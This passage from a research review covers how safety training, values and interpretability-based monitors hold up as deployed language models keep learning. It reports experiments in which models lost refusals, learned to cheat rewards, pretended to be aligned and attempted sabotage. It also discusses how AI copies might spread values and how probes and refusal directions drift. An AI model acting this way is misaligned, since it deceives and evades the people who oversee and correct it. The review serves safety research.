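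The space inside the intervals runs out. In sequences with a model of 1.7 billion weights, the estimated total capacity was 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task used. The developer can make more room by rounding the updated weights to new codes. The paper calls this a major version. In the five cases measured, this step lowered average scores on a set of standard tests by about 0.8 percentage points. A major version is a natural point for a new release test, but the updates before it can also change behaviour, so they need testing too.

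### What the law says about modified models

European law already provides for systems that learn after release. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. *Recital 128*, which helps explain the Act's rules, treats a high-risk system as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance with the Act. The system should then undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

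*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that such learning must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. In effect, the exemption lets a system keep learning indefinitely but limits how far it may change. A provider could probably use the exemption for a hiring system that retrains each year on similar applications, if the assessment covered the likely effects. It would be much harder to use for an assistant that might learn almost anything from its users.

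CERRE also describes a case in which assessing each system separately isn't enough. A hospital uses one system to estimate the risks of surgery, and two other systems use those estimates to advise on anaesthesia and to watch for complications. An approved update to the first system could give the other two inputs outside the range their makers tested, even though nobody had changed those two systems.

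These rules do not yet apply. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements to late 2027 or 2028, and in June the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. General-purpose systems such as chatbots usually have no conformity assessment to use as a baseline, so CERRE considers the substantial-modification test a poor fit for them.

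The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code carry out lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, which can depend on elapsed time, training compute or user access. They also monitor the model after release and repeat the full risk assessment under specified conditions. They can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. This suits frequent updates better than a single test before release, provided the companies can tell when an old assessment is no longer appropriate.

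California's SB 53 (2025, text in the AGORA archive) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but these larger developers must describe how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

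The text also doesn't specify which earlier version a developer should compare a new one with. A developer that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one may never find a substantial modification, even if the model has changed completely since the last report.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, sees a wider problem with rules that treat a model as a finished product. If every user's copy learns separately, there may be at least as many models as users, and an audit before release can't cover what each copy later becomes. He gives the example of an insurance agent who unintentionally teaches a model to discriminate illegally through everyday use. The original developer had prevented this, and another company had adapted the model for insurance, so it is unclear whether the developer, that company or the agent should be liable. The agent caused the change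 but may be the least able to detect it. Responsibility is easier to assign for a system like Composer, because Cursor chooses the reward, runs the updates and decides whether to release each version.

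## Does safety training survive repeated updates?

Wilf-Townsend's insurance agent accidentally removes a safeguard. Ordinary fine-tuning can do the same. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could compromise a chat model's safety training, and that even harmless data could make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The researchers used 10,000 examples to teach Llama-2-7B to handle harmful requests safely, then trained separate copies on one further task each. The model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 maths problems, 46.4% after 10,000 programming examples, and only 6.2% after 5,000 film reviews to label as positive or negative. Each copy had only one round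 of training after the safety training, so we can't tell from these figures whether the damage grows with further rounds.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations. One is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, and the rest of the reply always follows from the opening. Further training on maths then rewards answers that start on the problem at once. If that lowers the chance of a refusing opening to 60%, the model complies 40% of the time, even though training hasn't changed how it continues from a given opening.

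Another explanation is that safety depends on a small part of the network. In one experiment, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. But it's unclear why an update for an unrelated task would change these weights much, when they are such a small share of the billions in a model.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the first steps of training do miss it but that later steps bend towards it. A model with two weights can illustrate this. Let x be a weight that the new task needs to change and y a weight that safety depends on, both starting at 0, and let the task's loss be −x + cxy. At the start, the gradient is zero in the y direction, so training moves only x. Once x has moved, the gradient in the y direction is cx, and y starts to move too. After training for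 a short time t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λy², it comes to about

λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the length of training therefore multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if safety depends on a few sensitive directions, the first updates avoid those directions, and the task's loss has this curvature. If the law held for a whole run, only one ten-thousandth of the final damage would be present at a safety test a tenth of the way through.

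The theorem covers the beginning of one training run on one task, so it doesn't predict what happens over a year of changing tasks. The paper's experiments also tested a different claim, that training does more harm when its weight changes overlap with the safety-sensitive directions. This mostly held when the researchers trained all the weights, but overlap and harm had no clear relation when they trained adapters.

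A third explanation, which researchers call elasticity, is that a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training did. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that cause this. From 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, they chose 3,000 in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each selection. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% after a random selection, and to 5.8% after examples with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples also left the model slightly closer to its pretrained version.

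Many of those examples called for a short answer where the model would normally write a long one. That doesn't fully fit the results of Alssum and colleagues, in which the film reviews needed the shortest answers and did the least harm. Perhaps a model that has learned to reply with a single label has little opportunity to say anything dangerous.

Researchers disagree about whether all this is just forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that generic forgetting alone doesn't adequately explain the loss. Results from Bach and colleagues give this some support. They tested a standard defence against forgetting that resists changes to weights important for earlier tasks. It cut average compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 17.4% in Qwen2.5, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% in Llama-3.1. Replay, the other standard defence, has worked much better. When Alssum and colleagues mixed in 250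 safety examples and trained the model to keep its original outputs on them, compliance after the maths training was 0.5% instead of 66.0%, and maths accuracy was about three points lower.

### What happens over several stages

The most informative test of repeated training is in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). The researchers taught models three harmless tasks (completing Python code, summarizing German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. Each stage used 5,000 examples, and the researchers merged its adapter into the weights before the next stage began. The table gives the percentage of 240 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B complied with. Before this training, it complied with 5.8%.

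| Order of tasks | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Average | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

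Every order left the model less safe than it began, and on average the first stage caused more than 60% of the damage. Some later stages made the model safer, though never as safe as the original. Science questions did little harm when they came first and the most when they came last. Mistral-7B, which had much weaker safety training, rose from 52.1% to an average of 64.3% after one stage and 70.8% after two, then fell to 68.7%.

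The damage also occurs when the task stays the same. When the researchers split 5,000 code examples into three stages, compliance still rose by 22.9 points in Llama and 17.5 in Mistral.

Llama also refused fewer harmless requests that merely look dangerous, going from 72.4% at first to an average of 12.3% after three stages. Many users would welcome that change, so a system that learns from their approval could learn to refuse less often in general, in addition to whatever damage unrelated tasks cause.

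In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a steeper and steadier decline. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science, in that order. Its safety score, which averages measures of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias, started at 91.4 and fell to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9 after successive stages. The drops grew over the first three stages and shrank over the last two, and they attribute the shrinking to the score approaching its floor. Changing the order of the first three subjects made little difference, with scores after all three between 40.5 and 44.9.

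This conflicts with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results on both order and levelling off. The tasks, models and measures all differed, and Guo and colleagues trained on each dataset three times, so both patterns could be real. But the starting score of 91.4 deserves some caution, because it implies a truthfulness score of at least 74 even if refusals and freedom from bias both scored the maximum of 100. The newer models that Bach and colleagues fine-tuned scored between about 38 and 50 on the same truthfulness test, although the two groups may have scored it differently.

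Bach and colleagues also trained three models on a sequence of four tasks, but they mostly report averages across stages. Ordinary fine-tuning gave average compliance rates of 36.7% for Qwen2.5, 44.2% for Llama-3.1 and 16.6% for a smaller Qwen3 model. The rates varied widely between stages, which fits the uneven pattern in the table better than it fits a steady decline.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer series of measurements from a single training run. Qwen models wrote their own programming problems and learned by solving them. The researchers tested safety every ten steps for 200 steps and found a clear downward trend, which they call cumulative. Nobody supplied harmful data, and no users took part. However, one of the two starting models was a base model that had not been trained as an assistant, so its decline is weak evidence of how well full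 safety training lasts.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a model could pass every intermediate safety check and still end up unsafe, but five stages are too few to tell whether safety would keep falling, level off or fluctuate.

### Keeping refusals in place

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested which part of replay protects safety. Before training began, they prepared 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. They mixed all 500 examples into every stage and used them in two ways. One trained the model on the written answers, and the other trained it to match the original model's scores for each possible next token. The table shows the results after three stages, averaged over three orders.

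| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

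Matching the original scores keeps a model about as safe as it was, which is useful only if it was safe to begin with. Written answers make even a weak model refuse almost all harmful requests, but they also led Mistral to refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in this deliberately difficult test. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

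One advantage of this method for deployment is that it doesn't require storing users' conversations, because the developer writes the 500 examples before release. But it isn't a complete defence. When Guo and colleagues mixed 10% safety data into each stage, their score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after three stages. One likely reason is that the score includes truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusals may do little to protect.

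Guo and colleagues' method identifies the directions in an adapter's weights that matter most for safety and removes most of each update's movement along them. If refusals still fall by more than 5%, it adds a short round of safety training. The score was 85.2 after three stages and 81.6 after five. A loss of about two points a stage is a large improvement, but that rate would still be too high over hundreds of stages of that size.

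Bach and colleagues use no safety data and train only on examples with mid-sized gradients. This lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama-3.1, with little effect on task performance. The method may be a poor fit for learning from users, though. When a user corrects something the model was confident about, the correction will usually produce a large gradient, so the filter would tend to discard what users most want the model to learn.

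### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can cause broader failures than the loss of refusals. Training on a narrow task can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in early 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, such as recommending that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so it depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the flaws.

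A common explanation is that the model contains many characters learned from human writing, and that deceptive examples strengthen a malicious one. Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this in 2025. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, so the damage can be easy to repair once someone notices it.

Training data containing bad advice, like data containing security flaws, can lead a model to give harmful answers. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, and the resulting models gave answers about as harmful as those of models trained on openly harmful examples. But the experiment tested the models with harmful requests, so it mainly shows a loss of refusals, not bad behaviour in ordinary conversation.

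For deployed systems, it matters most whether rewards for ordinary work could have the same effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in 2025. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, although nobody had trained it to do these things.

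After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also worked better, presumably because it broke the link between cheating and being a bad character.

Rewarding a model for its work can therefore trigger emergent misalignment when the reward reinforces cheating. The danger is realistic, since Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward during Cursor's normal training. But those exploits were milder than cheating on a test, and Anthropic deliberately taught the model in its experiment how to cheat. The experiment provides no evidence that rewarding honest success makes a model malicious. It does suggest that a release test with only chat questions could miss misalignment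 in a coding agent.

Shao and colleagues found related problems in systems that learn through notes. They had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion weights, spend three rounds fixing software bugs and writing down useful strategies. With those notes in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents invented records of which past actions had gone well. A medical agent whose records showed that reassurance had earned good feedback told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Neither result required changing the weights. The results also don't show that the agents' values changed, since an agent may just be copying what its notes describe as successful.

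### Could a model's values change through use?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that work could gradually change a model's goals, much as jobs can change people. People paid by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people who negotiate for a living may get better at manipulating others. A model that learns mostly from its job could likewise become the kind of agent that scores well at the job, even where that conflicts with the character its developer intended.

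The model's own reasoning could also cause the change. The essay uses researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to see its various values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person might start with common-sense morality and become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about total welfare. A model might start doing this because two of its goals conflict, because its instructions don't cover a new situation, or because it changes its mind about a concept, such as consciousness, that one of its values depends on. Developers may also encourage it, as Anthropic does by asking Claude to reflect on its core values.

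A frozen model without memory loses the results of such reflection when the conversation ends. If a model learns from its conversations, a conclusion can enter its notes or weights and affect what it does next month. Harmful change isn't inevitable, because reflection could also strengthen the values a model already has, and an agent may think hard about how to do its job without questioning why it does it.

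Copies that share weights or notes could then spread such a change. Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay adopts, adds that some values are especially likely to spread, because an AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape later copies of itself. Suppose one copy in 1,000 acquires such a value and each affected copy passes it to one more every week. The number of affected copies would double weekly, reaching nearly all of them after ten weeks. If monitoring caught most attempts to pass it on and restored the affected copies, the value would die out.

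These arguments are mostly conjecture. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) comes closest to testing them. In its test environments, initially aligned agents moved towards unaligned behaviour as they adapted to experience. The paper also studies how rule-breaking strategies spread when agents imitate each other. There is much less evidence of agents adopting values after reflection, which is different from a strategy spreading because it earns more reward.

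### Unlimited learning and continued character training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that good behaviour would last through what he calls open-ended continual learning. He means something like the last 30,000 years of human discovery, in which people invented new fields and built further fields on them, with no outside teacher. He doubts that language models can learn this way at all. But if they can, he argues, they will have to keep changing their weights, and eventually nearly all of their training data will come from this process.

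Learning after deployment needs some measure of success to keep it on track. Byrnes expects that measure to become an objective that the model pursues ever more ruthlessly, while the decent behaviour it picked up from human writing gets diluted away.

Developers can continue character training, which teaches a model to keep its intended personality and values, alongside other training. Suppose a model gets a million character examples before release and then learns from 100,000 work examples a day. After 100 days, the character examples make up 9% of the total, and after three years less than 1%. If one in every twenty new examples is character training, the share never falls below 5%. Human learning is also somewhat encouraging, because people interpret new experiences in light of values they already have and often notice when success at a smaller goal has led them away from what they care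 about.

Character training often has a model generate answers with a description of good character in its prompt, then trains it on those answers. Byrnes argues that this works because, in human writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to be fairly honest. If everyone who wrote such a promise then lied, the same training would produce a dishonest model. So the further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason there is to expect the description to have its usual effect.

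A developer could instead use a frozen model to judge whether the updated model has good character. Byrnes thinks a powerful learner would eventually find ways to fool a fixed judge, and that training gentle enough to prevent this would be too weak to correct a model that had already drifted far.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the original model's scores as a small-scale version of a fixed reference, which kept refusals close to their starting level for three stages. This is modest evidence for the reply. But Byrnes's argument is about learning with no limit on how far the weights may move, and refusing a familiar kind of harmful request is much simpler than keeping good values in a field no human has seen. No experiment here tests his scenario, and one would be hard to design with current models.

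The dispute may matter less for products like Composer. A coding assistant doesn't need to invent new sciences, and its developer can limit how far updates move the weights or return to an earlier checkpoint. If the weights stay close to the tested version, Byrnes's objection to character training is much weaker.

### Which safety findings carry over

On the continuity view, the basic warnings about fine-tuning apply after deployment without new experiments. Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave badly elsewhere. Neither finding depends on the model being unreleased, on who supplied the data or on whether people use the model between updates. Both came from ordinary training, so researchers had identified these risks before many products learned from their users.

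The size of the damage in these experiments can't be used to predict the damage to a deployed model like Composer. The experiments with several stages applied supervised fine-tuning to models with 4 to 9 billion weights, using thousands of examples per stage. Composer uses reinforcement learning on nearly on-policy data, which usually changes a model's other behaviour less, and the ordinary models that Bakman and colleagues tested hardly changed after a single gradient step. One update to a deployed model may therefore do far less harm than one of these stages. But the longest sequence tested here has five stages, and Composer gets about that many updates in a single day.

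Replay of safety examples is the most promising defence to carry over to learning after deployment, because the developer can choose the examples in advance, whatever users do. It worked over three stages, but it still needs testing under two conditions that those experiments lacked. Attackers may find new kinds of request that the chosen examples don't cover. Users may also reward the model for answering requests it should refuse, so that each update conflicts directly with the safety examples. This is a harder problem than in the sequences above, where the tasks were only unrelated to safety.

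## Do findings about a network's internal structure hold after it is updated?

Tests of refusals measure only a model's answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also checking the mechanism behind the answers. If researchers knew which parts of the network produce refusals, they could examine those parts after every batch of updates, and might notice damage before it affected any answers. This would suit a model that keeps learning, but only if findings about the network still hold as its weights change.

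### Features, circuits and probes

Interpretability research studies how a network computes its answers. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, such as Python code or a harmful request. It can be a single neuron or a direction that combines many neurons. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together compute something, such as the sum of two numbers.

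A probe detects a feature by giving the activations x a score w·x + b, where w and b come from labelled examples. A steering vector is a direction r used to change a feature. Adding r to x strengthens the feature, and if r has length 1, replacing x with x − (r·x)r removes it. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in 13 open models, while adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

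Researchers find w and r by studying one set of weights. If an update changes the layers that produce x, the same w may detect something else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that current methods assume the network stays fixed, and calls for "differential interpretability", which would test whether a feature survived the last million updates.

### Probes after further training

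A probe can keep working even when its feature has moved. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tsatsos then applied each model's probes, unchanged, to the developer's chat version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base model on 800,000 examples.

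The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, started at 0.88 to 0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

Geometry explains much of this. If the two kinds of prompt form round clouds of equal size, a probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them when the direction turns by an angle θ. A 30-degree turn leaves 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98%, slightly more than cos θ, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

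Small turns can add up over many updates, though. If every update turned the direction by one degree the same way, the probe would be useless after 90 updates. If each one-degree turn were in a new random direction, the probe would keep about 47% of the separation after 5,000 updates, and an AUC of 0.93 would fall to about 0.75.

A monitor also needs a cutoff above which it flags a prompt, and AUC does not measure how well any particular cutoff works. At the default cutoff, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models, so a developer who reuses a probe has to reset its cutoff. The probes also had a smaller advantage over a text-only classifier on this second set of prompts, so some of the performance that carried over may come from sensitivity to alarming words.

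Milder training moves features less. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to play each of 30 characters and trained a new probe for true statements each time. The new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. Tsatsos found similarities of at least 0.9998 between the old and new activations of some models trained only by reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for Composer, but a year of updates could move its activations much further than one laboratory run did.

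### The refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the refusal direction while they trained Mistral and Llama on three harmless tasks in a row. They extracted the direction again after each stage, compared it with the original and measured how many refusals disappeared when they removed it. The table shows the results after the last stage, for training with and without the safety examples described earlier.

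| Training | Mistral: similarity to original direction | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Llama: similarity to original direction | Llama: refusals lost when direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 52.1% | 1 | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 65% |
| With written answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 6% |
| With original scores | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 71% |

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with written answers turned the direction by almost the same angle, about 43 and 44 degrees. But training on the tasks alone made the model less safe, while training with written answers made it refuse nearly all harmful requests, so a monitor that measured only the angle could not have distinguished the two outcomes.

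The result for Llama is a bigger problem for steering. After training with written answers, the model refused all the harmful test prompts, but removing its newly extracted direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals, so they had come to depend mostly on something else. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined one direction at one fixed layer. A broader search might have found the new mechanism, but a developer who kept using the old tool would not know to look for it.

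*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifted throughout instruction fine-tuning in all three models it studied, and that it drifted fastest at the beginning. So a developer can't assume that a short update is too small to matter.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of features at once. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

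x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is a feature's direction in the dictionary and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. On any given token, fᵢ is zero for most features. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to keep using it after the model changes.

Early results were mostly good. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version. Transfer failed for the first Gemma model with 2 billion weights, whose chat version had moved unusually far from the base. The team also updated the Mistral dictionary with 5 million tokens, whereas training a new one took 800 million.

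*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) repeated the test on six newer pairs of models. When the chat models read chats, the share of the activations that the base dictionary failed to explain rose by 7–8%. Only 2–3% came from the change of model, and the rest from the change of text.

However, the same features were often active in different places. On tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the active features were the same. Galichin and colleagues also listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions for each of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, and only five were on both lists. A direction built from the chat model's list could switch off most of that model's safe behaviour, while one built from the base model's list had much less effect. The concepts in the dictionary were still useful, but fine-tuning had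 changed which of them produced refusals.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast in a model that had already been instruction-tuned, and so was closer to a deployed model. After Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on up to 2,000 examples of one task, the similarity between its raw activations and the originals was still at least 0.96. But in a late layer, the similarity between feature activations fell to 0.740 after 400 examples of a reasoning task and 0.557 after 2,000.

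Part of the gap may come from how these dictionaries work. A feature counts as zero until it passes a threshold, so if the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off. Large dictionaries can also contain several similar features, and a small change may replace one with another. A similarity of 0.557 means that a description of when a particular feature is active can go out of date quickly, but for these reasons it doesn't mean that nearly half the model's concepts changed.

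Developers can also use the dictionary to limit drift. In *From Weights to Features* (2026), Ning, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one task after another, keeping the base model's dictionary fixed and penalizing changes to the features on 200 stored examples from each earlier task. On a series of biomedical tasks, this preserved earlier skills better than any other method they tried. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed dictionary to successive checkpoints from long reinforcement learning runs and tracks each feature's average activation.

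### Circuits before and after

Studies from 2024 suggested that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits a model already has. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, point out that those studies often used tasks the model could already do. They instead trained Pythia-1.4B and two larger models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly on.

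In one study of fine-tuning, researchers treated the network as a graph of components (nodes) and connections (edges), and defined the circuit for each task as the 5% of edges that mattered most. Most of the nodes in these circuits stayed the same during fine-tuning, but the edges changed two to three times as much. Many of the changed edges were in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. A list of the components involved in a task may therefore stay accurate longer than a diagram of the connections between them.

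The circuits changed less and less as training went on, but each model was improving at a single fixed task. A deployed model's circuits might not settle in the same way if its tasks keep changing, as they do for a coding assistant whose users move between projects.

### Low-loss paths between versions

Two findings about the weights themselves support the continuity view. One is that a model and its fine-tuned versions often lie in the same low-loss region. To test this, researchers mix the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two versions:

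θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

They then measure the loss as λ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss rises well above its values at both ends, a loss barrier separates the versions.

Suppose a model's output is the product of its two weights and the right answer is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives 0. The pair (1.25, 0.8) also gives 1, and the point halfway between it and (1, 1) gives 1.0125.

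In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network, made two copies and finished training them separately. If the copies had shared enough early training, no barrier separated them, meaning that networks made by mixing their weights performed about as well as the copies did. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced this and notes that the shared training can be quite short. Versions of one language model share all of pretraining, and *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that mixing the weights of a chat model and a reasoning model gives working models.

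Networks trained separately from the start usually have a high loss barrier between them. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), reordering one network's units to match the other's can sometimes remove it. If the gradient changes at most β times as fast as the weights, the loss midway between two versions a distance d apart can exceed the average of their losses by at most βd²/8, so doubling the distance quadruples this limit. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that guarantees for combining models are tighter when the models are close together. The finding therefore suits a model that stays near its tested version, but gives little assurance about one whose weights can move without limit.

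Models along a low-loss path can also differ in behaviour that the loss doesn't measure. If researchers measure the loss on code, every model along the path could write good code while some answer harmful requests.

### Adding and subtracting updates

The second finding concerns task vectors, which are calculated by subtracting the original model's weights from a fine-tuned model's. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed that adding the task vectors of two fine-tuned models to the original could give it both skills, and that subtracting a task vector could weaken the corresponding skill.

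This is exact for a single gradient step, because the gradient of the sum of two losses is the sum of their gradients. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that the match gets worse with further training, because later steps start from weights that have already changed.

The earlier model with two weights shows the difference. Its weights start at (0, 0), and the squared errors are (w₁ − 1)² on task A and (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²/2 on task B. Training follows the gradient of half the squared error, so one step of size 0.1 gives (0.1, 0) on A and (0.1, 0.1) on B. Their sum, (0.2, 0.1), equals the result of one step on the two losses added together, and it reduces both errors. But training to completion gives (1, 0) on A and (1, 1) on B. Their sum, (2, 1), overshoots and leaves the squared error on A at 1, the same as before any training.

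In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), extending fine-tuning from 256 to 2,048 steps raised the average accuracy of separate language models from 78.2% to 81.9%. But with every method, combining the longer-trained models gave results at least 2.4% worse than combining the shorter-trained ones. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) finds a limit on how many models can usefully be combined.

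A deployed model's current weights are its starting weights plus the sum of its updates. A developer may want to subtract one update, for instance because it came from poisoned data, but later updates depend on earlier ones. In the two-weight model, training on A and then B moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting A's update leaves (0.5, 0.5), whereas training on B alone would have given (1, 1). After a thousand later updates, subtracting an early one may remove some of its effect, but it doesn't recreate the model that would have existed without it.

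### Millidge's argument about memory

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Continual Learning Explains Interesting Phenomena Human Memory*, gives a general reason to expect that such findings may not hold. A long-term memory stores pointers to representations elsewhere in the brain, such as the general idea of a friend, rather than the full experience. Continual learning keeps changing those representations, so old pointers gradually stop matching them. Refreshing every memory after each change would solve the problem, but the work would grow with the number of memories. The same problem affects any two parts of a system that exchange representations while both are learning.

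Millidge calls the argument mostly speculation but thinks it could explain why adults remember so little of early childhood. He suggests that the brain copes by having its parts communicate regularly, limiting how fast representations change, and largely freezing the interface between parts after an early period. Baseten's warning about updating general models is based on this argument.

Probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries can partly test this, because they are stored objects that refer to a model's internal representations. The evidence supports Millidge's premise that these representations move. But the stored objects often still worked after one round of fine-tuning, even when directions had turned by 30 degrees. Brains also seem to tolerate a lot of change in their representations. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) describes how neural representations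 keep changing in animals whose behaviour stays stable.

Refreshing stored vectors may also take less compute than Millidge suggests. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred features between language models of different sizes using a map of the form Mx + b. If a map like this also works between old and new versions of one model, a developer could learn it once and use it to translate every stored vector. The compute needed to learn the map would not depend on the number of memories.

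The argument is stronger for knowledge that a model rarely uses. When training includes a task, gradients adjust all the layers involved so that they keep working together, much like the regular communication Millidge describes. Training doesn't make these adjustments for knowledge it no longer covers. Millidge notes that people who return to an instrument after years are rusty but recover quickly, and Zheng and colleagues' model also regained its lost facts after brief retraining.

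A memory bank has the problem Millidge describes if the system searches it by comparing vectors from an old version of the model with vectors from a new one. Notes stored as ordinary text mostly avoid this problem, because the new version can read them again. Millidge gives language as an example of a frozen interface.

### What to check again

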